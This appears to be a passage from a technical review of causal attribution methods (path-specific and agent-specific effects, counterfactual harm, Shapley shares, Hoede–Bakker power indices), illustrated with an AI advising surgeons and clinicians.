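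The useful figure depends on the decision someone has to make. A hospital considering a ban on alarming language needs to know what would happen if the AI reported the same findings plainly. The probability of surgery would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, so the relevant effect of framing is 0.2. If a hospital is instead worried that alarming language might lead to more operations on patients with no new findings, it needs the pure effect, which is 0.

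When an operation has already followed an urgent report, the first comparison seems more appropriate because it starts from what the AI actually wrote. Applying the same test to content gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, but the two figures then add up to 0.7, more than the total effect, so they cannot serve as shares of it. Each figure measures what removing that feature would have prevented.

### The recanting witness

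Dividing the report into parts is easier than dividing the consequences of what the surgeon comes to believe. Suppose the urgent report makes her worry about the patient. Her belief about the danger affects whether she operates, and it also affects how closely she monitors the patient afterwards. Both can affect recovery. We want to know how much of the report's effect on recovery travels through the decision to operate alone:

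report → belief → decision → recovery.

Pearl's construction requires the arrow from belief to monitoring to carry the value the belief would have had after the plain report. The surgeon would have to decide based on the belief the urgent report gave her, then monitor the same patient based on the belief the plain report would have given her.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. A variable is a recanting witness if a chosen route leads to it from the action, and both a chosen route and an excluded route lead from it to the outcome. They prove that if the graph contains one, experiments cannot in general determine the path-specific effect, even if researchers can set every variable in the graph.

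In their medical example, AZT, a drug for AIDS patients, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Researchers might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Experiments cannot answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

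The proof constructs two models that agree in every experiment but disagree about the counterfactual. We can adapt it to two hospitals, each with three equally common kinds of day:

| Kind of day | Hospital A, plain report | Hospital A, urgent report | Hospital B, plain report | Hospital B, urgent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worried | Calm | Worried | Worried |
| 2 | Calm | Worried | Calm | Worried |
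| 3 | Calm | Worried | Calm | Calm |

The surgeon operates and monitors the patient closely when she is worried, and does neither when she is calm. Suppose a patient recovers if the surgeon does at least one of these. In both hospitals, 1/3 of patients recover after plain reports and 2/3 after urgent ones. An experimenter who assigned reports, beliefs, operations and monitoring at random, in any combination, would also get the same results in both hospitals.

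If the decision follows the urgent report and the monitoring follows the plain one, every patient in Hospital A recovers, because on every kind of day she is worried after exactly one of the two reports. In Hospital B, 2/3 of patients recover. After plain reports, 1/3 recover in either hospital, so the effect through the decision alone is 2/3 in Hospital A and 1/3 in Hospital B.

The two hospitals differ in whether an urgent report can ever calm the surgeon. If we could rule that out, only Hospital B's pattern would fit the data, and the effect would be 1/3. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as another exception. If the operation and the monitoring each added a fixed amount to the patient's chances, the average would depend only on how often the surgeon was worried after each report, not on whether she was worried after both reports on the same day.

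The patient's fear affected both the surgeon's choice and the recovery. Measuring it did not help because it was also a recanting witness.

Avin and colleagues also prove that experiments determine the path-specific effect if there is no recanting witness and the chance terms of different variables are independent. Every such effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action.

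Separating content from framing passes this test, even if both work by changing the surgeon's belief. To find the effect of content, we block the arrow from the report to its framing. We then need to consider only one belief for the surgeon, the one she would form if she read the extra finding in plain words.

Finding out how the wording worked is harder. Alarming language might raise her estimate of the danger, or it might make her too anxious to think clearly. If a higher estimate also makes her more anxious, the estimate is itself a recanting witness. Experiments could then measure how much the wording changed her decisions, but not how much of that change came from her estimate alone.

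### Two ways round the problem

The first is to ask about components of the action instead of routes through the graph, as with the nicotine-free cigarette. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser develop this approach in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) explains that, in the simplest case, the approach assumes that one component of the action affects the outcome only through the mediator and the other only directly.

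This arrangement fails when there is a recanting witness, because any component of the report that changes the surgeon's belief will affect both her decision and her monitoring. We can treat the belief-changing part of the report as a separate component, but we then measure its combined effect through both routes. Andrews and Didelez therefore find that the effects of such components, which they call separable effects, no longer reflect mediation through the mediator alone. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) objects that the strategies Robins and Richardson proposed for such cases change the original causal question.

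They do, and this matters if we want to know what happened through the surgeon's decision alone. It matters less for judging the AI's conduct, because a developer can change the findings an AI reports or the words it uses, but cannot choose which of the surgeon's later actions her belief will influence.

The second way keeps the question about routes but redefines the intervention. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, treat each arrow as a channel that carries information from one variable to the next. A path intervention sends a new value along one route and lets the other channels carry what they naturally would. Each variable on the route gets a copy. For example, a copy of the surgeon's belief, formed from the urgent report, determines whether she operates, while her actual belief, formed from the plain report, determines how closely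 she monitors the patient.

Each copy's chance term is drawn independently from the same distribution as the original's. Ordinary data are then enough to calculate the result even with a recanting witness, if the graph is correct and the chance terms of different variables are independent. But Gong and Zhu state that their quantity differs from Pearl's, and the example of the two hospitals shows by how much. The copied belief is "worried" with probability 2/3 and the actual belief with probability 1/3. Since the two beliefs are independent, the patient recovers with probability 1 − (1/3 × 2/3) = 7/9.

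If we send the plain report along the same route instead, the probability is 1 − (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9. The difference of 2/9 is the same in both hospitals, whereas Pearl's definition gives 2/3 and 1/3. The 5/9 is odd because every channel carries the plain report, but only 1/3 of patients actually recover after plain reports. The extra recoveries come from days on which the surgeon is worried when she decides and calm when she monitors, or the reverse, which never happens in either hospital. Like the lottery in an interventional effect, the method gets a definite answer by breaking a connection within one person's mind, so it is a poor guide to what the AI did through the surgeon.

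A belief that nobody records is still a common cause of the decision and the monitoring, even if it is left out of the graph. This weakens Gong and Zhu's complaint that, under the older approach, adding a variable such as belief to the graph can make an effect impossible to identify, when more information ought to help.

### Varying content and framing separately

If an AI uses alarming words whenever it reports a serious finding and never otherwise, we cannot tell from its past reports whether the wording or the finding moved the surgeon. Déletang and colleagues faced the same problem with an agent trained in a simulated maze where the type of floor always matched the position of the reward. They trained a second agent on all four combinations of floor and reward position. Unlike the first, it went to the reward whatever the floor, though the two agents had looked almost identical while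 the floor and the reward went together.

A hospital would need to assign all four reports in the table at random. The reports are easy to produce, since an editor or another AI can rewrite a report without altering its findings, but they may not isolate content from framing.

The surgeon may sensibly treat the word "urgent" as a sign of high risk, but random assignment breaks the connection between the word and the risk. A surgeon who knew the word was assigned at random would learn to ignore it, while one who did not know would still treat it as evidence. The experiment would measure a real effect either way, but the effect would resemble that of the AI's ordinary reports only if the surgeon did not know, and it would then include some effect of information as well as framing.

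Some combinations of content and framing may also make little sense. The surgeon might take an alarming report with no new findings for a mistake, which would explain why alarming words had no effect on their own in the second version of the example. Some features of a report don't fit clearly into either category. If the AI leaves out a reassuring test result, it has changed the content, but it may have done so only to make the remaining findings seem more alarming. An analyst has to decide whether to count the omission as content or framing before calculating anything, and the decision can change the result.

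### Harm done directly and harm done through someone else

An average effect can hide harm to particular people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients recover, but half of the patients the second treatment kills would have recovered without it.

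Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, which here is no treatment. They count the difference only when the person would have been better off under the default:

harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))],

where U now stands for utility, a measure of how well off the person is, and the average is over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The expected harm of the first treatment is 0, and that of the second is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

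They then define path-specific harm by adapting the construction for path-specific effects. In one example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she had not, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob's utility is 1 if he has his clubs and 0 if he does not. The total harm is 0, because he would have lost the clubs anyway. To find the direct harm, we block the arrow from Alice's action to Eve's by holding Eve's action as it actually was, which means she steals nothing. If Alice does not steal the clubs either, Bob keeps them, so the direct harm is 1.

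This matches the common judgement that Alice harmed Bob, but blocking causal paths through other people does not always give a sensible answer. Richens and colleagues compare two cases. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots Bob to spare him the pain. The two cases have equivalent causal models, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, since Alice fired because of what Eve would otherwise have done.

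Richens and colleagues accept that the question "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, and they let the analyst choose the default action and the routes. Some choices give misleading answers. In another of their examples, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier, so the officer's total harm is 0. But blocking only the arrow to the second sharpshooter makes it look as though a rescue would have succeeded. Their definition allows this choice of routes, but Richens and colleagues reject it because it does not match the question people mean to ask.

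Whether an adviser is judged to have caused harm can depend entirely on which causal paths are counted. If the AI's report affects the patient only through the surgeon's choice, its direct harm is always 0, no matter how misleading the report or how needless the operation. Excluding effects that pass through other agents' actions, as in the golf clubs case, would therefore clear any AI that only gives advice.

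We could instead count only the harm that the wording causes through the surgeon's choice. Suppose none of the operations is needed and each reduces the patient's utility by 1. With the plain report as the default, the urgent report causes an expected harm of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, of which the framing path accounts for 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. That figure stays the same even if alarming words have no effect on their own, because path-specific harm keeps the excluded arrows at their actual values and so starts from the report the AI actually wrote.

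## Agent-specific effects: tracing influence through repeated decisions

The surgeon read one report and made one decision, but in intensive care an AI and a clinician may treat the same patient for days, each responding to what the other has done. If the clinician rejects the AI's first proposal, the patient's condition develops differently, the AI proposes something else next, and she has a new decision to make. The first proposal still has an effect through her, but through a series of decisions rather than a single one, and the AI's later proposals help shape those decisions.

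Standard mediation analysis rarely deals with such cases. As Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, most of it concerns people who receive one treatment at one time. Their method splits the effect of a repeated treatment into immediate and delayed parts, and each of those into direct and mediated parts, but it does not divide the effect among decision-makers.

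*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) traces influence through repeated decisions in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI proposes a treatment, and a clinician either accepts it or overrides it with her own. Suppose the AI proposes treatment C, the patient dies, and we work out that proposing treatment E would probably have saved him. E may have been the better treatment. Or it may have been no better, and proposing it would have helped only because the clinician would have overridden it with a treatment that worked.

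If there is only one round, a path-specific effect can separate these explanations. We block the arrow from the AI's proposal to the patient. The clinician still responds to E, but if she lets the proposal stand, the patient receives C. Any change in the outcome then comes from her response. With two or more rounds, it is no longer obvious which arrows to block.

### The definition and a two-round example

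Triantafyllou and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, models in which the current state and the agents' actions fix the probabilities of the next state. They choose one or more agents, here the clinician, and compare three worlds:

- In the actual world, everything happens as it did.
- In the alternative world, the AI makes a different first proposal and everyone then responds naturally, including the AI itself.
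- In the mixed world, the AI makes its actual first proposal. After that, the chosen agents act as they would in the alternative world, and all other agents act as they did in the actual world.

The agent-specific effect is the probability of the outcome in the mixed world minus its probability in the actual world. For two rounds, let a₁ and a₂ be the AI's actual proposals and a₁′ the alternative first proposal. Let D₁(a₁′) and D₂(a₁′) be the decisions the clinician would have made after a₁′. The clinician-specific effect on survival is

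P(Y(a₁, D₁(a₁′), a₂, D₂(a₁′)) = 1 | actual run) − P(Y = 1 | actual run).

The last term is 0 or 1, because we know whether the patient survived.

Here is an invented case. The AI proposes a mild antibiotic and the clinician lets it stand. In the second round the patient looks stable, the AI proposes continuing with the antibiotic alone, she lets that stand too, and the patient dies. The AI could have proposed a strong antibiotic instead, which fights the infection better but makes blood pressure fall alarmingly. The AI would then have proposed adding vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The clinician pays no attention to the AI's proposals. She takes over whenever a patient is critical, so she would have ordered vasopressors herself. Given everything in the record, this patient's chances of survival are:

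| | Antibiotic alone in round two | Vasopressors added in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Mild antibiotic in round one | 0 | 0.6 |
| Strong antibiotic in round one | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the alternative world, the patient gets the strong antibiotic and then vasopressors, so the total effect of the different proposal is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. In the mixed world, he gets the mild antibiotic and looks stable, and the AI again proposes the antibiotic alone, but the clinician orders vasopressors as she would for a critical patient. His chance of survival is 0.6, so the clinician-specific effect is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Most of the strong antibiotic's benefit would therefore have come from prompting the clinician to order vasopressors.

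### Why path-specific effects give the wrong answer

The obvious extension of the one-round method misses an effect that reaches the clinician through the patient's condition. It blocks the arrow from the AI's first proposal to the patient and fixes the AI's second proposal at what it actually was. In the example, the result is zero. The clinician's first decision does not depend on the AI's proposal, so the patient gets the mild antibiotic and looks stable, and the clinician has no reason to take over. The strong antibiotic would have changed what she did in the second round by changing the patient's condition, but the blocked arrow keeps that condition as it was.

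Restoring the arrow and fixing only the AI's second proposal causes a different error. Suppose another clinician never overrides the AI. The patient now gets the strong antibiotic, followed by the antibiotic alone, and his chance of survival rises from 0 to 0.1. This method counts the increase as an effect through the clinician, although she accepts every proposal in every world. The agent-specific effect is correctly zero, because in the mixed world the patient receives the two treatments he actually received.

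Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that path-specific effects cannot always express the agent-specific effect because they combine values from only two worlds. The clinician's decisions must come from a world in which the AI and the patient have both responded to the new proposal, while the AI's later actions must come from the actual world. The researchers define a broader quantity, the fixed path-specific effect, which has a second set of blocked arrows and covers both path-specific and agent-specific effects.

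### What the records leave open

In the mixed world, the patient's response to later treatment depends on the condition the mild antibiotic leaves him in after the first round, while the clinician's decisions depend on the condition the strong one leaves him in. These requirements are incompatible, which makes his condition a recanting witness. Triantafyllou and colleagues use this to prove that data, including experimental data, cannot in general determine even the average agent-specific effect once the outcome lies far enough ahead for a later decision to matter. The effect in a single recorded run is even harder to determine because it involves events that contradict the record.

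They avoid the problem with an assumption they call noise monotonicity. It says that each variable's possible values can be ranked so that, for any fixed values of its causes, a larger chance term never produces a lower-ranked value. The surgeon's equation, C = 1 if U ≤ 0.3 + 0.5R, satisfies this if refusing ranks above operating, which is why that model gave a single figure, 62.5%, for the share of operations that depended on the framing.

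Under this assumption, ordinary probabilities determine how often a variable would take the value x under causes p and the value x′ under causes q:

P(X(p) = x and X(q) = x′) = max(0, min[P(X ≤ x | p), P(X ≤ x′ | q)] − max[P(X < x | p), P(X < x′ | q)]).

Each value corresponds to an interval in the chance term's range, and the formula gives the length of the overlap between two intervals. For the surgeon, the intervals for refusing after a plain report and operating after a framed one overlap by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

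With only two possible values, both rankings give the same answer. With three, the answer can depend on the ranking. Suppose a clinician gives patients in one condition either antibiotics or vasopressors, with equal probability, and patients in another condition either vasopressors or ventilation, with equal probability. She has just given vasopressors to a patient in the first condition. If the ranking is antibiotics, vasopressors, ventilation, she would certainly have given him ventilation had he been in the second condition. If it is antibiotics, ventilation, vasopressors, she would certainly have given him vasopressors. These treatments have no natural medical ranking, and her past decisions fit both.

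Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any ranking there is a noise-monotonic model that reproduces all the observed probabilities. They count this in the assumption's favour, since it places no limits on how patients or agents behave. But it also means that no amount of data could show the ranking to be wrong, which is the same complaint made about cross-world independence. Their method also assumes that the chance terms are independent of one another, so it would fail if, for example, something missing from the record affected both the clinician's decisions and the patient's recovery.

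### How the algorithm works

Given a model and a recorded run, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw a set of chance terms that is consistent with everything in the record.
2. Keep those chance terms, replace the AI's action with the alternative, and run the model forward. Note what the clinician does in each round.
3. Go back to the AI's actual action with the same chance terms. Run the model again, forcing the clinician to take the actions noted in step 2 and the AI to take its actual later actions. Note the outcome.
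4. Repeat with new draws. The estimate is the proportion of runs with the outcome of interest, minus 1 if that outcome actually occurred and 0 if it did not.

If noise monotonicity holds and the ranking is right, the estimate is correct on average. Triantafyllou and colleagues used 100 draws for each effect.

### Simulated clinicians

Their sepsis simulator describes a patient by four vital signs and whether the patient has diabetes. The eight treatments are the possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation, and the aim is to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them earlier. To give the clinician reasons to override the AI, the researchers trained the AI on a version of the simulator that overstated the effect of antibiotics and understated that of vasopressors. The trust level is a number that sets how readily the clinician accepts the AI's proposals.

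The researchers simulated 100 failed treatments at each trust level and looked for points where a single different action by either agent would probably have prevented the death. They kept the 9,197 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI actions they kept had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Most of the benefit of these actions depended on the clinician responding differently, so anyone who looked only at the total effect would have mistaken them for better proposals. The 40% figure covers only unusually consequential actions in runs that ended badly, so it does not describe the AI's proposals in general.

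The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific measure was still positive at that point, the same error as in the two-round example.

To test the assumptions, the researchers used a game where they knew the right answers. In it, six agents cross a small network and try to end up evenly spread over three final positions. Small errors in the estimates of the agents' behavior did little damage, but the wrong ranking of the possible moves could distort the effects substantially. The exact reverse of the right ranking did relatively little harm, as we should expect, because reversing both the ranking and the direction of the chance term leaves the same model.

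Nobody knows the right ranking for the sepsis simulator, so the researchers repeated the analysis with five random rankings and found similar trends each time. This supports the claim that the average effect falls as trust rises. It gives much less support to a figure for a particular patient, which is usually needed to attribute responsibility for a death.

A more cautious method gives a range that covers every causal model compatible with the data. According to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which derives such ranges, they can be too wide to be useful without further assumptions, and the problem compounds over several rounds. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also accounts for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

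Lally and colleagues assume something about how an observed outcome bears on what would otherwise have happened, but they do not commit to one causal model. In a simple navigation task, their plans averaged 34.6 points under the least favourable model, while plans based on one popular model averaged −4.8. Nobody has yet combined such ranges with agent-specific effects, though Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest something similar.

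### Dividing the total effect

In the two-round example, 0.6 of the total effect of 0.8 runs through the clinician. To account for the rest, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) divides a total effect between the agents and the state of their environment, which here is the patient's condition.

The agents' part is the agent-specific effect with every agent chosen, so that everyone's later actions come from the alternative world. In the example it is 0.6. The state's part might seem to be the effect of the strong antibiotic with everyone's later actions held as they actually were, which is 0.1. But the two add up to only 0.7. What does hold is that

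total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect.

The reverse state-specific effect is the change in outcome when the first treatment in the alternative world is switched back to the actual one and everyone's later actions stay as they were in the alternative world. Survival falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the effect is −0.2, and 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8.

This has the same form as Pearl's formula for direct and indirect effects, and it depends on order in the same way. The agents' share is 75% if their actions change first, but 87.5% if the patient's condition changes first.

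In one simulated sepsis case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. If she had overridden the AI and given vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82. About 0.374 of this effect (45.6%) comes from changes in what she and the AI would have done afterwards, and about 0.446 (54.4%) from changes in the patient's condition. The researchers also divide the second part among time steps, by how much each step reduces the uncertainty about it. They attribute nearly all of this part to the patient's condition at step 13.

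### Sharing the agents' part

The effects of separate agents need not sum to their joint effect either. In the two-round example, the clinician would have ordered vasopressors in the alternative world, and the AI would have proposed them. Either change alone would give the patient vasopressors in the mixed world, because the clinician let the AI's second proposal stand in the actual world. Each agent therefore has an effect of 0.6, and their joint effect is also 0.6.

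Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the joint effect with the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games. It switches the agents to their alternative behavior one at a time, credits each with the change it makes, and averages over all possible orders. For two agents, the clinician's share is

½ × [effect of clinician alone − 0] + ½ × [effect of both − effect of AI alone] = ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.3.

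The AI also gets 0.3. If the clinician never overrides, the AI gets the full 0.6 and she gets nothing.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a joint effect among agents that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the joint effect, an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing, agents that always make the same difference get the same share, and an agent's share depends only on the differences it makes and never falls when those differences grow. In another 8,728 selected actions from the sepsis simulator, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to it. The number of combinations to evaluate grows exponentially with the number of agents, but this is not a problem with one clinician and one AI.

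### Is a share of the effect a share of control?

The four conditions make the Shapley value a fair way of dividing an effect. None of them concerns control, and an agent's share of the effect can differ from how much control the agent had.

A clinician-specific effect of 0.6, like the indirect effect, could mean either that the clinician noticed a danger and corrected it or that the AI worded its proposal to provoke that response. The simulations cannot distinguish these cases. They vary how readily the clinician overrides the AI, but they do not model how the AI's wording or arguments might persuade her.

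A low figure is just as ambiguous. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the measure could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI, and it does in their simulator, because trust is the only thing they vary. In a hospital, though, one clinician might check every proposal carefully and agree with it, while another approves them all unread. If neither would have overridden the AI in the alternative world, both have an effect of zero. But both could have overridden it, and the first would have done so if the proposal had been bad enough. The measure compares a person's behavior in two particular worlds, while control also concerns what the person could have done in others.

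The treatment of advisers is more troubling. In another experiment, a language model acted as a planner, instructing two software agents that collected and delivered objects. When the researchers forced one agent to pick up a different object, the planner responded with a new instruction about where to take it. The planner's share of the effect was still zero, because it could change the environment only through the agents, and once the calculation has fixed what they do, the planner's instructions make no further difference.

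The same would be true of the surgeon's AI if it wrote her a series of reports. However persuasive the later reports were, their influence would count towards her share, and the AI's share would be zero. The sepsis AI gets a share only because its proposals take effect unless the clinician overrides them. In this analysis, an adviser that only persuades can be the origin of an effect but never one of the agents that carry it.

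Triantafyllou and colleagues do use their shares to argue about blame, but they add a premise about knowledge. They suggest that the clinician in the sepsis case could have foreseen how her treatment would affect the patient but perhaps not how the AI would respond, especially if she had never worked with that version of it. If so, she should bear 73.5% of the blame for her action, which is the whole effect except the AI's share. This conclusion depends heavily on what she could foresee, so the same effects would support a different verdict if she knew the AI well.

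Shares can also mislead when an action works in opposite directions. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, analyses a simple chain in which one step's output contributes half of the result directly and half through a later step. The later step copies that output nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. When the output is reversed, the two halves cancel, so the first step's total effect is zero even though its direct effect is 0.25. Mahale also compares two ways of identifying the most important step in the chain. The first is to find the point at which the outcome became settled, and the second is to find the step whose own action made the most difference. The results differ in 52 of 60 runs. People who ask who controlled an outcome could mean either.

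### Beyond the simulator

Later work has extended these ideas mainly to teams of AI agents, not to hospitals. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) measures how a change in one language model's output spreads through a team and alters the team's final answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step in an AI agent's run and has the agent redo every later decision. Its validation uses artificial models whose causal structure is known. Mahale planned a test on a working system that makes regulated decisions, but had no such system available and published the plan without results. Ge and colleagues analysed real data from a mobile health study, but they studied treatments, not how an AI and a human respond to each other.

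Missing records are part of the difficulty. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role. The Act's logging requirements for those systems do not apply until December 2027. Mahale finds that even these requirements will not call for a record of how a system's parts affected one another in a particular case.

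Better logs would help most where all the agents are programs, which researchers can in principle rerun with the same chance terms, though this takes care. Mahale cites a test in which a language model on its least random setting gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 attempts, because the server's load affected its calculations. A hospital can record every proposal, override and vital sign, but it still has to infer what a human clinician would have done after a proposal she never saw. Triantafyllou and colleagues call for empirical studies, and for a check that the measure agrees with human intuitions, before anyone uses it in fields such as healthcare.

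## Inclination, decision and real authority: measuring power before influence has acted

The clinician in the sepsis case received credit for every effect that passed through her decisions, while an adviser that only persuaded her would have received none. Two older theories can give the opposite result because they measure power before the decision. One, from mathematical sociology, starts from what people wanted before anyone influenced them, and the other, from economics, starts from what people know. In both, someone who makes the final decision can have little or no power.

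### Whose leaning prevails

Hoede and Bakker set out the first theory in *A Theory of Decisional Power* (1982). A group has to accept or reject a proposal. Each member, or player, has an inclination, which is what they would choose before anyone influenced them. An influence function B turns the list of inclinations, i, into a list of decisions, B(i). A rule gd then turns the decisions into a result, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. With n players, the decisional power of player k, now known as the Hoede–Bakker index, is

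HB(k) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ gd(B(i)), summing over every list i in which k leans towards yes.

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such lists, so the index is the average result when k wants a yes. Hoede and Bakker require that reversing everyone's inclination reverses the result, and that changing a player's inclination from no to yes never turns a yes result into a no. The index then equals the proportion of cases in which the result matches k's inclination, minus the proportion in which it doesn't (Rusinowska and de Swart, 2007, *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index*). The index treats all combinations of inclinations as equally likely.

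Suppose the AI recommends for or against surgery, and the surgeon has already formed a view from the scan. The result is whatever she decides, but she always follows the AI:

| AI's recommendation | Surgeon's inclination | Surgeon's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | Operate | Operate | +1 |
| Operate | Refuse | Operate | +1 |
| Refuse | Operate | Refuse | −1 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | −1 |

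The AI favours surgery in the first two rows, so its index is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The surgeon leans towards surgery in the first and third rows, so hers is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. In a preliminary version of their article, Rusinowska and de Swart get the same scores for any pair in which one player always follows the other. Hoede and Bakker call a player with an index of 1 a dictator, although the AI here cannot perform the surgery itself.

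Now suppose the surgeon follows the AI with probability q and otherwise keeps to her own view. The original influence function leaves no room for chance, but we can take an average. When the two agree, both get what they favour. When they disagree, the AI's recommendation prevails with probability q. The scores are

AI: ½ × 1 + ½ × [q − (1 − q)] = q

Surgeon: ½ × 1 + ½ × [(1 − q) − q] = 1 − q.

If q is 5/7, as in Oberman's model of advice, the surgeon's index is 2/7, the same as her guaranteed chance of refusing in that model.

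The surgeon can score 0 even though the operation depends entirely on her decision, because the index measures the total effect of her inclination, not of her decision. If the AI recommends each option half the time, the probability of an operation is 1 − q/2 when she leans towards surgery and q/2 when she leans against it, a difference of 1 − q. When she always follows the AI, q = 1 and her inclination has no effect, although her decision still has an effect of 1.

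The scores do not always add up to 1. If three people vote independently and the majority wins, each has an index of 1/2. Rusinowska and de Swart prove that, for an odd number of independent voters under majority rule, the index equals the absolute Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power. A voter's Banzhaf index is the proportion of the other voters' possible vote combinations in which that voter decides the result. With three voters, each decides the result when the other two split, which happens in half of the combinations.

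The two measures give different results when an apparently equal vote hides one voter's influence over another. Rusinowska and de Swart imagine a family that accepts a proposal only if both parents vote yes. The father always votes the way the mother leans. The Banzhaf index would give each parent 1/2, but the Hoede–Bakker index gives the mother 1 and the father 0. She is a kind of hidden dictator, because the voting rule alone doesn't reveal her control.

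### Separating influence from the result

The index can also miss influence altogether. Grabisch and Rusinowska (2010), in *A model of influence in a social network*, object that it hides the influence function, because it compares inclinations only with the final result. In their example, a mother, a father and a child vote by majority on a Sunday bicycle trip. The child votes with his parents whenever they agree and otherwise follows his own inclination. All three have an index of 1/2, although the parents influence the child and he influences nobody. The child's deference never changes the result, because two parents who agree already have a majority.

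Grabisch and Rusinowska's remedy is to measure influence separately. Their possibility influence index takes all the cases in which two players' inclinations differ and gives the proportion in which the second player decides in line with the first. The mother's influence on the child is 1/2, because he gives in to her only when the father agrees with her. Their certainty influence index counts only the cases in which everyone else leans against the first player, so that nobody else could have produced the change. On this index, the mother's influence is 0. For the two parents acting together, both indices are 1.

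The choice between these indices would matter to a surgeon advised by several AI systems, because a hospital that tested them one at a time could underestimate or overestimate their joint influence. In *Influence Indices* (Grabisch and Rusinowska, 2007), a fourth player gives in to three others only when all three agree. Each of the three has a possibility index of 1/4, so their separate scores add up to 3/4, but their joint influence is 1. If the fourth player instead follows the majority of the three, their separate scores add up to 9/4 and their joint influence is still 1.

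Another index measures opposite influence, which occurs when someone who agreed with another player decides against them. Grabisch and Rusinowska have in mind a child asserting his independence. A surgeon who distrusted an AI so much that she always did the opposite of what it recommended would be as much under its influence as one who always obeyed it.

Grabisch and Rusinowska then propose a second measure of power, which counts how often the result matches a player's decision instead of the player's inclination. With one adviser and equally likely inclinations, the various measures give:

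| Measure | Surgeon | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hoede–Bakker index | 1 − q | q |
| Influence on the other's decision | 0 | q |
| Power based on decisions | 1 | q |

The surgeon scores 1 on the last measure however often she gives in, since the result always matches her decision. This fits the view that the human's choice settles the matter. Grabisch and Rusinowska do not regard either measure of power as better. They think the choice between them depends on whether success means that a player's decision prevails or that the player's original inclination does.

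The assumption of equal odds also needs care. In the original example, the AI always favoured surgery and the surgeon leaned that way 30% of the time. The result therefore matches the AI's recommendation in 80% of cases and her inclination in 50%. But if she had ignored the AI, the result would still have matched its recommendation in 30% of cases. Grabisch and Rusinowska cite the political scientist Brian Barry's equation for this: success = decisiveness + luck. Equal odds remove luck from the Hoede–Bakker index because chance agreements and chance disagreements cancel. The index then describes a range of imaginary disagreements and may be a poor guide to the ones that actually arise.

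### A surgeon with no view of her own

All these measures except the last assume that the decider had an inclination. But if the surgeon opens the AI's report before she looks at the scan, she has no earlier inclination for the advice to change.

If we define her inclination as what she would have decided without the report, taking silence as the reference action, the AI would count as having overridden an opinion that nobody ever held. Without the report, she would have studied the scan herself, so the inclination would come from work she never did.

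We could also assume she was equally likely to lean either way. The formula already does this, and it gives 0 to any surgeon who always follows the AI. It therefore gives the same score to a surgeon who had no opinion and to one whom the AI talked out of a firm, well-founded opinion. Most people would see a loss of power in the second case and perhaps only a division of labour in the first.

A third approach, in Rusinowska's *On the not-preference-based Hoede-Bakker index*, replaces inclinations with feasible strategies, the courses of action open to each player. This works for a surgeon with no prior view, but it no longer compares the result with what she wanted. Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether a measure of power should consider what people want. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, defend the use of preferences against Braham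 and Holler, who had argued that analysts should ignore them. Ignoring preferences is a serious drawback when studying influenced choice, because a change in what someone wants may be the only evidence of influence.

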